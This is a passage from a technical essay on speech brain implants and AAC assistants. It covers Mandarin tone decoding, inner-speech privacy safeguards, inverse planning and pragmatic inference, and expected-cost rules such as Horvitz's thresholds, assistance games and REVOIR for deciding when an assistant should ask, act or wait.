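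Listeners often use pitch to recognize a question, and in Mandarin they also use it to distinguish words that otherwise sound the same. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) describes a woman with ALS in Shanghai whose second implant reads the brain activity behind these tones. After more than a month of training, the system decoded about 80 characters a minute with over 95% accuracy when she attempted to speak, and about 110 with over 90% when she spoke silently, the same trade-off between speed and accuracy as in T15's tests. The tone signal provides evidence from the speaker herself, which reduces the number of words sharing a syllable that a language model must choose among.

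### Inner speech

Attempting to speak is tiring for someone who can barely move their face or control their breath. Imagining the words would be easier, but people also talk to themselves in their heads, and they don't want a device to say all of it.

Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied both possibilities in four people with implants, including T15. In the speech areas of the motor cortex, an imagined word produced much the same pattern of activity as an attempted one, but weaker. Three of the participants then imagined whole sentences while a decoder transcribed them in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoder got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong. Two of them also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates between 26% and 54%. These error rates are too high for daily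 use, but the participants preferred imagining speech to attempting it because it took less effort and looked more natural.

In those tests people imagined sentences on request. Finding out whether an implant also picks up unprompted thoughts is harder, because a language model can produce plausible words from almost any signal. In one test, Kunz and colleagues asked two participants to count shapes of a certain colour in a grid, without telling them to count in words. They decoded the recordings with a language model that contained only numbers and had no information about their order, since a model with that information could have produced a rising count from any signal. Their model would also output numbers for any recording, but nothing in it would make them rise. The decoded numbers rose over the course of a trial, but the same analysis found no rise in recordings of imagined sentences.

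Kunz and colleagues also tested free thought by asking people to think of, for example, a favourite film quote. The decoder produced more words than when people tried to clear their minds, but the output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers chose not to publish the phrases because they could not tell whether the phrases reflected what the participants had thought.

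Even so, a decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode imagined sentences better than chance, so an ordinary speech implant might output private speech. Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. The first relies on a difference they found in the overall level of activity between attempted and imagined speech, which they call the motor-intent dimension. They trained a decoder on both kinds of speech and labelled all the imagined sentences as silence. It then largely ignored inner speech and decoded attempted speech as well as before, but they tested this only on recordings, not in live use.

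Someone who wants to communicate by inner speech can't use that method, because it would block everything they try to say. They can use the second safeguard, a keyword they say in their head to unlock the decoder. In live tests with one participant, the system was 98.75% accurate at detecting whether she had said the keyword. That figure combines two kinds of error. If the system misses the keyword, she has to repeat it, but if it unlocks by mistake, it may voice a private thought. People think all day, so even a low rate of false unlocks per thought could result in many of them.

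T15's interface also has a simpler protection. The synthesiser speaks a sentence only when he selects that option, so it would not say a leaked thought aloud, though the thought might appear on his screen, where a visitor could read it.

### Scalp recordings and slower spellers

Electrodes on the scalp avoid surgery, but the skull and the tissue beneath it blur together the activity of millions of neurons. *Toward Neuroadaptive Communication Interfaces* (2026) warns against confusing demonstrations of non-invasive speech decoding with open-vocabulary systems that people could use. Yang and colleagues distinguish three tasks that can all produce text: picking the right item from a set of candidates, transcribing exact words, and reconstructing the general meaning. A system that picks well from candidates may be useful, but that does not show it could transcribe a sentence that was not listed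 in advance.

Practical scalp systems therefore tend to have the person choose from a set of options. In a common design, letters flash in turn on a screen and the software tries to detect the brain's response to the letter the person wants. Identifying that letter reliably usually takes several rounds of flashes, which helps explain why the earlier publicly available BCIs in the first table averaged less than one word a minute.

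Some implants also give up speed for simplicity. *Advancements in the application of brain-computer interfaces based on different paradigms*, a review of BCIs for ALS, describes a fully implanted system that let a person with late-stage ALS type at home by thinking about moving a hand, with 89% accuracy. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*, another review, describes an implant that recognised just six spoken commands and worked for three months without recalibration. The worst error its decoder can make is to choose the wrong command, because it cannot invent a sentence.

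People with the slowest and noisiest signals gain the most from a language model that fills in what is missing, but their signals are also the least likely to outweigh the model's predictions when those are wrong.

### Guessing when answers are quick

The decoder in a speech implant guesses which words the person tried to say, and an assistant may then guess what they want beyond those words. A faster implant still has to guess the words, but the assistant has less reason to guess the rest because the person can say more in the same time.

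Suppose the assistant of the woman who enters only "window" is now 90% sure which action she wants. Over ten such requests, asking each time would require ten one-word answers from her, while acting each time would lead to about one mistake, which she would have to correct with "no close it". The table compares the two policies at several of the rates reported so far.

| Channel | Ten one-word answers | One correction | Time saved by guessing |
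|---|---|---|---|
| Switch scanning, 1.7 words a minute | 353 seconds | 78 seconds | 275 seconds |
| Gaze typing, 8.1 | 74 seconds | 16 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Typing implant, 22 | 27 seconds | 6 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Speech implant, 56 | 11 seconds | 2 seconds | 8 seconds |

In every row, guessing risks one wrong action. It saves someone who scans with a switch more than four and a half minutes, and they may well think that worthwhile. Someone with a speech implant saves only eight seconds, and few people would risk sending a doctor the wrong message for that. The hand typists who tried SpeakFaster were in a similar position.

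The table leaves out the time it takes to read or hear a question, which a faster channel does not shorten. At two seconds per question, guessing would save the implant user 28 seconds instead of eight, still about a tenth of what it would save the person who scans. Answering also takes effort beyond the time spent. T15 chose silent speech, which shows that fatigue matters even at 56 words a minute, and an interrupting question can be needless even if he could answer it in a second.

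A spoken answer passes through the same decoder as the original request, so it can be misread too. If the decoder has just confused "old" with "cold", asking "Did you say cold?" adds another chance of error, and a one-word reply gives the language model little context. T15 confirms and corrects with his eyes instead. He selects a button by looking at it steadily for between half a second and a second, and the eye tracker's mistakes are unrelated to the decoder's.

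## Inferring a person's goal from a few words or movements

Once the right words are on the screen, the assistant still has to work out what the person wants done. In the first "window" example, it relied on estimates, such as a probability of 0.6 that the woman would stop at one word if she wanted the window opened. One way to get such estimates is to model how people with a given goal choose their movements and words. The assistant can then run the model backwards to infer the goal from the person's choice.

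### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) expressed this idea mathematically in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. In their model, an observer assumes that people pursue their goals fairly efficiently, works out what someone with each possible goal would do, and favours the goals that best explain what the person did. The observer again updates by Bayes' rule, with goals as the intents and actions as the input.

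The probability of an action under each goal comes from a model of planning. Every step towards a goal has a cost, and a perfectly rational person would always take the cheapest route. Real people take detours and make mistakes, so the model treats them as noisily rational, which means that cheaper actions are more probable but not certain:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and the cost is the expected total cost of reaching the goal if the person starts with that action. The rationality parameter β sets how consistently people choose the lowest-cost action. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is large they almost always choose the lowest-cost action.

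β also determines how much an observer can learn from a single action. For example, a man steers a powered wheelchair to a junction. The kitchen is four metres away if he turns left and six if he turns right, and for the bedroom the distances are reversed. Each metre takes one unit of effort. Before he turns left, the observer considers both rooms equally likely to be his goal.

| β | Probability that he is going to the kitchen |
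|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 99.8% |

If the true value for this man is 0.5 and his wheelchair's software assumes 3, the software will treat a weak hint as near proof.

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. Sixteen participants watched animated dots, described to them as aliens, move through simple mazes towards one of three marked goals. The animations paused partway, at 99 different points in total, and participants rated how likely each goal was. They used what a dot had not done as evidence. In mazes where a wall had a gap, they gave a lower rating to the goal that the gap led to most directly when the dot went around the wall instead of through the gap.

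A model in which the dot had one fixed goal correlated with participants' ratings at 0.82. Allowing the goal to change along the way raised the correlation to 0.97, because the fixed-goal model had to treat changes of direction as noise. But a crude rule that used only the latest movement reached 0.96. It failed mainly when that movement fitted two goals equally well and the earlier path made one of them more likely. In a second experiment, participants judged afterwards what the dot had been aiming for at an earlier moment. The fixed-goal model's correlation fell to 0.57, while the changing-goal model's was 0.95.

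These correlations show that inverse planning resembles human judgement in small mazes with labelled goals, but do not measure how often such judgements are right about a real person.

### What an omitted word means

Words can be treated as actions too. Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on a table, and someone says "blue". Both blue objects fit, but a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one object, so the blue square is the better guess. Working out what a speaker means from what they said and what they could have said instead is called pragmatic inference.

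*Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) turned this reasoning into a formula. It assumes that the speaker chooses among the true words in inverse proportion to how many objects each word fits. A speaker who means the blue square therefore says "blue" with probability 1/2, and one who means the blue circle says it with probability 1/3. If both objects were equally likely beforehand, a listener who hears "blue" should think there is a 60% chance that the speaker means the square. The researchers asked 263 people to bet on which object a speaker meant. To measure how much each object stood out regardless of the word, they took bets from another 276 people who were told only that the speaker had used an unknown word. Predictions that combined the formula with this second set of bets had a correlation of 0.99 with the first group's bets, or 0.87 when predictions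 of 0 or 100% were excluded.

The approach grew into the Rational Speech Act framework. *Practical introduction to RSA* (2021) describes three layers in its basic version. A literal listener takes words at face value, a speaker chooses words with that listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener reasons about the speaker. The speaker's choice follows the same pattern as the wheelchair driver's:

P(message | intent) ∝ exp(α × [log L(intent | message) − cost of message])

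L is the probability the literal listener assigns to the intent after reading the message, and α is another rationality parameter. Frank and Goodman included the cost term but held it constant because their words were similarly complex, and left its effect to future work. *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics* (2018) notes that cost can simply increase with message length. For someone who types with her eyes, it is natural to measure that length in keystrokes.

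In this invented version of the "window" case, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.8 that the woman wants the window opened and 0.2 that she is reporting it broken. If she wants it opened, she always types "window", which takes six keystrokes. If she is reporting it broken, she can type either "window" or "window broken", which takes 13 keystrokes, including the space. Her α is 1.

The literal listener in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) starts from the same prior probabilities, so it gives "broken" a probability of 0.2 after the short message and 1 after the long one. If typing takes no effort, a woman with a broken window chooses the short message with a probability of 0.2 / (0.2 + 1), or 1/6. When the assistant sees only "window", it multiplies 1/6 by the prior of 0.2 and gets 0.033 for "broken", compared with 0.8 for opening. It then divides by the total,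 which gives "broken" a probability of 4%.

Now suppose each keystroke takes 0.5 units of effort. The long message needs seven more keystrokes than the short one, so its weight falls from 1 to exp(−3.5), about 0.03. She will now stop at "window" 87% of the time even when the window is broken. If she types only "window", the same calculation gives "broken" a probability of about 18%.

| Cost per keystroke | Chance she types only "window" if it is broken | Belief in "broken" after "window" |
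|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 29% | 7% |
| 0.25 | 54% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 18% |
| 1 | 99.5% | 20% |

When words take more effort, what a person leaves unsaid is weaker evidence of what they want. As the effort rises, the belief levels off at the prior of 20%, because she eventually types "window" whichever of the two things she means, and the word no longer helps tell them apart. An assistant tuned on people who type easily would estimate a 1 in 25 chance of being wrong about her, but the actual chance is between 1 in 6 and 1 in 5.

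The exact numbers depend on the modelling choices. A literal listener that treats both intents as equally likely, as Frank and Goodman's does with objects, gives 8% and 19% instead of 4% and 18%. Changing α matters more. *Colors in Context* (2017) says that the more reliably a speaker picks the best wording, the more a listener should infer when the speaker departs from it. In the window case, doubling α to 2 lowers the figure for effortless typing from 4% to 1%. But it raises the figure for effortful typing from 18% to nearly 20%, because a more consistent speaker who finds typing hard also saves keystrokes more consistently.

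An assistant could estimate how much effort each word takes a person by checking her records for how often she added a clarifying word when it turned out she needed one. If she tires during the day, each word takes more effort by evening, and the assistant should read the same one-word message differently. The model also assumes that she chooses her words based on how she expects the assistant to interpret them, but a new user may have no idea how it will interpret "window".

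### Language models as a source of intents

Both methods require the probability that a person with a given goal would say a particular sentence. Frank and Goodman could calculate such probabilities by counting objects. Nobody can write them down for all of English, but a language model can supply them.

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that works this way. For every possible goal, it computes a plan covering both the person's actions and its own. From each plan it derives short commands the person might give, such as "hand over key 1, which is blue". A language model, given a few examples of commands paired with ordinary sentences, then estimates how likely someone giving each command would be to phrase it as the person did. CLIPS combines these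 estimates with the person's movements, scored by the noisily rational formula, and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain plausible.

In one test problem, the person sets out three plates and asks for "the forks and knives". A helper who considers the person's plan as well as the words will bring three of each. In another problem, the person asks the helper to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. CLIPS can't infer which gem the person wants, so it chooses the door that leads to both.

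The assistant must not treat its own behaviour as evidence of what the person wants. If it has been standing still and treats that as part of the person's plan, it will infer that they want something they can do without help. This error would be especially harmful to someone who relies on the assistant for most physical tasks.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles with keys, doors and four gems, and on 25 simulated household tasks. The table gives the average probability that each version assigned to the true goal.

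| Evidence used | Gem puzzles | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Words and movements | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Movements only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

A hundred people who judged the gem puzzles averaged 0.67. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, scored 0.29, though that is weak evidence about current models. In both settings, the simulated person also spent less effort with CLIPS than with the versions that used only one kind of evidence.

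A person who can barely move provides few movements to learn from, so the words-only row may be closer to how an AAC assistant would perform. Each problem also came with a complete list of possible goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that listing everything stops working once there are too many goals, plans and commands.

A language model can also write the list of possible goals. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called GOOD that keeps a changing set of goals in plain language. In the paper's example, a shopper starts with "buy cake ingredients", narrows this to a vanilla cake for 12 and later adds "no dairy". After each round of conversation, the model proposes new goals, including some that the person has only implied, and removes those that no longer fit. One version of GOOD then compares the remaining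 candidates in pairs, asking the model which is more likely given the conversation, and uses each candidate's share of wins as an estimate of its probability. The agent uses the likely candidates to choose its next action and can ask about the doubtful ones.

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was guaranteed to be among 20 candidates, comparing candidates in pairs ranked it first every time. Asking a model to pick the most likely candidate, or to give each one a probability, worked 56% to 63% of the time. They then had a model generate ten candidates per question, with no guarantee that any was right. Pairwise comparison could not make up for a poor list, and its accuracy fell to 33.3%, no better than asking a model for the answer directly. The test was small, and quiz questions are not a sample of what people ask an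 assistant for, but the size of the drop suggests that proposing intents deserves more attention than ranking them.

In full conversations about groceries, household chores and programming, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat agents that did not track goals, though it used slightly more compute. Language models played the users and also gave most of the scores. In a small check on groceries and chores, their scores for the agents' actions ranked the methods much as human raters did. However, one of the scores rewarded gathering a broad range of information, and a conversation could run to 30 rounds. A gaze typist who needs half a minute for a short reply would not want an assistant tuned for that score.

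AAC input also differs from the text that language models usually see. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) warn that the probabilities language models give to text are often sensitive to typing errors and length. A message such as "wndow" might therefore shift the belief for reasons unrelated to what the woman wants. Their assistant also keeps a small weighted set of proposed intents, but it has a model rate how well each one fits the conversation. This may avoid the problem, though the rating is only a rough substitute for a probability.

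### When the true intent is not on the list

An assistant that uses Bayes' rule can become confident in the wrong intent when the right one is missing from its list, because the final division makes the probabilities of the listed intents add up to 1 however badly they all fit. Suppose the woman types "window robin" because she wants to tell a visitor about a bird. The assistant considers only two intents, that she wants the window opened or that she wants it closed, and treats them as equally likely. It estimates the chance of that message as 1 in 1,000 if she wants the window opened and 1 in 10,000 if she wants it closed. Neither intent explains the message well, but the assistant ends up 91% sure that it should open the window.

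Reserving some probability for "something else" helps. If "something else" has a prior of 5% and a 2% chance of producing an odd message like this one, its probability rises to 66% and that of opening drops to 31%. The 2% is hard to choose because nobody can say how people would express an unspecified intent.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) offers another remedy. In its example, a person pushes a robot arm down to make it carry cups close to the table, but distance to the table isn't on the robot's list of things people might care about. An ordinary robot would take the push as evidence for whichever listed objective fitted it least badly. The robot in the paper infers β along with the objective. If the person's behaviour looks far from rational under every objective,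 the estimate of β falls, and the robot treats this as a sign that it may not understand the input.

Bobu and colleagues tried the method on a real robot arm with only a few possible objectives. They also point out a more basic limit, which is that a goal missing from the list can resemble a listed one so closely that the mismatch passes for slight noise. This becomes more likely as the list grows richer, and exposing the error then takes much more input, which an AAC user can't easily provide. A low β is also ambiguous, because a man with an unsteady hand may look irrational under every goal on the list even when the right one is there.

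The person therefore needs a way to bypass the system's guesses. Frisch and colleagues stress that an AAC system must accept whatever someone wants to enter, including names, acronyms and passwords that no model would predict.

### A prior built from other people

A language model learns what people usually want largely from text by people who type or speak without difficulty. Someone who depends on a ventilator and a carer makes requests that are rare in that text.

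This problem gets worse when typing takes effort. With effort set at 0.5 per keystroke, the word "window" lowered the assistant's belief in "broken" only from 20% to 18%, so that belief still came almost entirely from the prior. If the latch in this woman's room has been failing for weeks, the right prior for her might be 50%, and the right belief after "window" would be close to that. If typing took no effort, she would usually have added "broken" and corrected the assistant.

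Knowing about the person and the moment can improve the prior. In the generated scenes that Lacosse and colleagues used for abbreviation expansion, withholding the speaker's motive, emotion and degree of explicitness lowered a model's accuracy by 17 percentage points, even though it still knew the objects and the setting. An assistant can also learn from a record of what a person has asked for before. But that record contains only what she found worth the effort of saying, and perhaps some poor guesses that she accepted because she was tired. It is also little help in inferring a wish she has never expressed.

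### Overconfidence and changes of mind

Ma and colleagues report that language-model agents often make confident assumptions about a user's intent early in a conversation and then fail to recover. The formal model in the wheelchair example can have the same problem. With β at 3, one left turn raises the estimated probability that the man wants the kitchen to 99.8%. If he then makes an equally clear move towards the bedroom, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the estimate returns to 50%, although he may have changed his mind and now want the bedroom.

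Allowing for changes of goal, as Baker and colleagues' best model does, largely fixes this. If the software assumes a 5% chance that he changes which room he wants between moves, the second move raises the probability of the bedroom to 96%. But earlier movements then count for less, so one accidental movement can overturn a correct inference. That assumed chance therefore has to suit how often the person changes their mind and how often they slip.

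Counting the same evidence repeatedly also creates false confidence. An eye tracker might take ten readings while someone glances at the window, each 1.5 times as likely if they want it opened as if they want it closed. Multiplying the ratios as if each reading were a separate choice gives odds of 58 to 1 in favour of "open it". But the readings all come from one glance, so the odds should be nearer 1.5 to 1.

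A developer can check whether the assistant is overconfident by comparing its probabilities with the outcomes. Guesses it gives a 90% probability should be right about nine times in ten. This check requires knowing what the person meant. Frisch and colleagues call measuring intent a significant methodological challenge, and asking the person to confirm every guess would take the effort the guesses were supposed to save.

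### Slips that look like choices

The parameter β describes errors in choosing, but a person with a motor impairment may choose well and then produce the wrong movement. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) models the two kinds of error separately for sip-and-puff control, in which a person operates a device by sucking or blowing through a straw, softly or hard. Tiredness, stress and saliva in the straw can all turn one signal into another.

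In a hypothetical example, a soft puff moves a robot forward and a hard puff switches it to another direction of movement. The person is halfway along a straight stretch, so the assistant estimates a 90% chance that they want to keep going. Their soft puffs register as hard 20% of the time, and their hard puffs register correctly 90% of the time. When the sensor registers a hard puff, the odds that the person meant a soft one are 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.9, or two to one, so treating the puff as hard would be wrong two times in three.

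Gopinath and colleagues measured such error rates for each of ten people. One task tested whether they remembered which breath did what, and another tested whether they could produce it. The participants then steered a simulated robot along set paths. The software stepped in only when its inference differed from the sensor reading and its confidence was fairly high. Replacing the mistaken breath with the inferred one gave the shortest times and significantly reduced the reported workload. Blocking the breath without replacing it took longer than giving no help at all, probably because people had to stop and think about the right input.

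In this experiment, the software was given the path each person was supposed to follow. At home, an assistant would have to infer the destination from the same breaths it was trying to correct. If it inferred the wrong destination, it could mistake deliberate attempts to turn away for slips and "correct" them too. The error rates also go out of date as the person tires or a disease progresses, and measuring them again requires another series of carefully controlled breaths.

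## Deciding whether to ask, act or wait for more input

When deciding what to do, the assistant has to consider what it believes the person wants and weigh the harm of a mistake against the effort of preventing one.

### The expected-cost rule

The expected cost of an action is its cost under each possible intent, multiplied by the probability of that intent and added up:

expected cost of an action = Σ P(intent) × cost(action, intent)

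In the window example, the assistant was 56% sure that the woman wanted the window opened and 33% sure that she wanted it closed. Suppose a correct guess takes none of her time and a wrong one takes the 16 seconds she needs to type "no close it". Her expected loss of time is then 0.44 × 16, or about 7 seconds, if the assistant opens the window, and about 11 seconds if it closes it.

When some mistakes are worse than others, the best action may not be the one that fits the most likely intent. Suppose the assistant estimates a 60% chance that she wants a repair and a 40% chance that she wants the window opened, and she would type for ten minutes to avoid a pointless visit from a repair firm. Calling the firm has an expected loss of 0.4 × 600 = 240 seconds of typing, compared with about 10 seconds for opening the window. Opening the window is therefore better, though asking her would probably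 be better still.

Asking and waiting follow the same rule, with the effort of the extra input added:

expected cost of asking = effort + Σ P(answer) × lowest expected cost after that answer

The assistant works out this figure for each option and takes the lowest.

### Guess, letter or list

The man who tested SpeakFaster in the lab took about 4 seconds per keystroke and 13 seconds to choose from a list of sentences. Suppose, using invented error rates, that he is partway through a sentence and the assistant's best guess is wrong 40% of the time. One more letter would reduce the error rate to 15%. Showing him a list would reduce it to 5% rather than zero, because he may still select the wrong sentence.

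Let L be the penalty for a wrong utterance, measured in seconds. It includes the time he needs to correct the mistake and any extra time he would spend typing to avoid saying the wrong thing.

| Choice | Expected cost in seconds | If L is 10 | If L is 50 | If L is 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak the best guess | 0.4L | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Wait for one more letter | 4 + 0.15L | 5.5 | 11.5 | 34 |
| Show a list | 13 + 0.05L | 13.5 | 15.5 | 23 |

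Guessing and waiting for a letter have the same expected loss when 0.4L = 4 + 0.15L, so L = 16 seconds. Waiting for a letter and showing the list have the same expected loss when L is 90 seconds. The assistant should therefore guess if L is below 16 seconds, wait for a letter if it is between 16 and 90, and show the list if it is above 90. A slip in front of his family might need only a short correction, but for a wrong message to a doctor about his medication, L is probably far above 90.

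The boundaries depend on the person and the situation. In unscripted dialogue the same man took 21 seconds to choose from a list, which would raise the upper boundary to 170. For someone who scans with a switch and needs 7 seconds per letter, the lower boundary would rise to 28. If a letter reduced the error only to 30%, waiting for it would never be the best choice, and the assistant should switch from guessing to the list when L reaches about 37. Waiting is also useless if the person has finished typing.

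### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much an answer is expected to improve the outcome, before subtracting the effort of giving it. Ronald Howard analysed it in *Information Value Theory* (1966). In the example above, the list is worth 0.35L because it lowers the chance of a wrong utterance by 35 percentage points. Answering takes 13 seconds of effort, so the question is worth asking if L is 200, which makes the list worth 70 seconds, but not if L is 10, which makes it worth 3.5 seconds.

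An answer is useful only if it could change what the assistant does. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues restate the standard argument. Before the answer arrives, the beliefs it might lead to average out to the current belief, so the expected loss from any fixed action also averages out to its current value. Asking therefore gains nothing if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the person said, but it helps on average if some answers would lead to a better action. Having the answer can't make the expected outcome worse, because the assistant could always ignore it. Asking can still be a mistake, though, because answering takes the person effort.

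Many systems instead choose the question with the highest information gain, meaning the one expected to reduce uncertainty most. Uncertainty is usually measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the woman wants the window opened rather than closed, but has no idea whether she is asking for her own comfort or her visitor's. These systems would ask whose comfort she has in mind, because the answer would remove a full bit of uncertainty, even though it would not change what the assistant does with the window. Asking "open or close?" would remove only 0.47 bits, but it would prevent a 10% chance of a 16-second correction. That saves 1.6 seconds on average, so the expected-cost rule would select this question only if she could answer it in less time than that.

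### Thresholds for acting, asking and doing nothing

An assistant can also turn these costs into probability thresholds, which are quicker to apply. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes this approach in LookOut, a Microsoft research program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. A text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

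Let B be the benefit of acting when the person wants the action, compared with doing nothing, and H the harm of acting when they don't. Acting is better than doing nothing when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, where p is the probability that they want it. The threshold is therefore:

p* = H / (H + B)

Horvitz gives each of the four outcomes a utility between 0 and 1, which leads to the same threshold. Opening the window when the woman wants it open saves her about 7 seconds of typing "open". Opening it when she doesn't wastes 16 seconds of her time, so the threshold p* is 16/(16 + 7), or about 70%.

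Suppose the assistant can ask "Open the window?" and she can answer yes or no in 3 seconds. Asking is better than doing nothing if 7p is more than 3, which means p is above 43%. Asking is better than acting if 16 × (1 − p) is more than 3, which means p is below 81%. At 56%, the assistant should ask.

If she needs more than about 4.9 seconds to answer, the assistant should not ask, because at every probability either acting or letting her continue is better. Asking can become the best choice again if a mistake would do more harm. If opening the window wrongly lost her 160 seconds and she could answer in 3, the assistant should ask until it was 98% sure.

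The thresholds depend on context. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm to someone concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting. The threshold is lower for someone in a hurry, as an AAC user in a live conversation usually is, because doing nothing is worse for them.

Horvitz also recommends "doing less" under uncertainty. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the most likely week and let the user pick. An assistant unsure what the woman wants done about the window could tell the carer that she wants something done about it. The carer can see the room and may already know what she wants.

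Horvitz also measured when people wanted help. They spent more time reading long messages before turning to the calendar, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those messages. It could also learn each user's timing. An AAC assistant could record how long someone normally pauses between letters and treat only a much longer pause as a sign that they have finished. Horvitz gives no figures on how often LookOut made the right choice, so the paper is stronger support for the reasoning than for the claim that the thresholds helped anyone.

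### When the answer may be wrong

People who answer through a weak muscle signal or a BCI can't always make themselves understood even with a yes or no. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, derive a condition that takes this into account. Their system maintains an assistant's long-term memory and has to decide whether a statement that contradicts a remembered preference is a genuine change of mind. It should ask when:

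e > κ + ε

Here e is the chance that the best guess is wrong, ε is the chance that the answer is wrong, and κ is the burden of the question as a fraction of the harm of a mistake. Acting now leads to a mistake with probability e. Asking adds the burden κ and still leads to a mistake with probability ε.

Suppose a man answers through a BCI that misreads 10% of his answers. A question takes 6 seconds of his time and a mistake takes 60, so κ is 0.1. The assistant should ask only if its guess has more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

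If the BCI misreads 30% of his answers and the assistant is already 75% sure that he means yes, asking one question is useless even if it takes no time. A "no" would lower the assistant's confidence only to 56%, so it would act on "yes" whatever he answered.

Asking twice can help if the misreadings are independent. If the assistant abandons its guess only after two "no" answers, its chance of error falls from 25% to 19.5%. It needs the second question only when the first answer is "no", which happens 40% of the time. At 5 seconds per question, asking takes 7 seconds on average, which is worthwhile if a mistake wastes more than about two minutes.

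Hossain and colleagues make several assumptions that may not hold for AAC users. They treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad and the two possibilities as equally likely before any evidence. They also assume that the channel misreads "yes" and "no" equally often, and less than half the time. But when someone who blinks for "yes" and does nothing for "no" gets tired, "yes" is misread much more often than "no". For a given true answer, the errors must also not depend on the earlier conversation. A decoder that uses a language model to interpret replies breaks this assumption, because it tends to err towards whatever the conversation made likely. Finally, the derivation covers only assistants that act on the answer alone once they have asked.

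Hossain and colleagues say that the theorem is not evidence about how accurate real answers are. Their working system doesn't apply the condition. It asks when its uncertainty about what to do with a memory passes a threshold, which they set to allow at most one question in twelve interactions. When they replayed the histories of 40 people, stored annotations supplied error-free answers, so the test doesn't show how the system handles unreliable replies.

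### Assistance games

All these rules penalize the assistant for the person's effort and for the harm its mistakes cause. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this arrangement as what is now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The robot starts with a prior over the possibilities and learns from what the person does. It aims to satisfy the person's desires rather than adopt them as its own. For example, if it sees someone making coffee every morning, it should try to get coffee for that person, not for itself.

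When the robot and the person share a reward, the robot has a reason to learn and the person has a reason to teach, even if the designer specifies neither as a separate goal. If the person's effort reduces that reward, a needless question also lowers the robot's reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example of a woman teaching a robot what she wants. She can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two paperclips and knew nothing about her preferences beforehand will infer a fairly strong liking for paperclips and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each,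 worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. An AAC user does something similar when she types a letter that a close relative wouldn't need, because she expects it to steer the software.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the robot can act optimally using the current state of the world and its belief about the reward, without the full history. This justifies building an assistant around such a belief, although finding the optimal behaviour can still be very hard. The optimum also assumes that the person and robot can agree on their strategies in advance, which a new user and an unfamiliar assistant have not done. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the person's best move also depends on the robot's belief. Someone who can see the assistant's current guesses is therefore better placed to choose the next letter.

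### REVOIR

In September 2026, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapted the assistance game to conversation in a method called REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning). The shared reward is the quality of the final result minus the user's costs of reading questions, writing answers and receiving wrong actions. To answer an ambiguous question, REVOIR goes through these steps:

1. A language model proposes five possible intents and weights each one by how well it fits the conversation.
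2. The model drafts the answer it would give now and scores the draft against each intent. The weighted average of the scores, minus the cost of reading the answer, is the value of acting.
3. The model proposes five clarifying questions. For each question, it simulates the reply of a user with each intent, updates its belief, drafts a new answer and scores that.
4. It averages the new scores and subtracts the costs of the question and the reply, which gives the value of asking.
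5. If the best question has a higher value than acting, it asks that question. Otherwise it gives its answer.

If the user can correct a wrong answer, acting also produces information. REVOIR then adds the expected value of a second attempt, minus the effort of the correction. It estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the weight of the most likely intent, so an overconfident assistant will expect too few corrections.

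REVOIR can use any cost function, but the one in its question-answering test would not suit AAC users, for whom the penalty would have to start with the first keystroke. In that test, a message carries no penalty up to a set number of words, and the penalty then rises gradually. The smallest limit is 50 words per message, which would take about six minutes by gaze typing and half an hour by switch scanning at the average rates given earlier.

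### REVOIR on ambiguous questions

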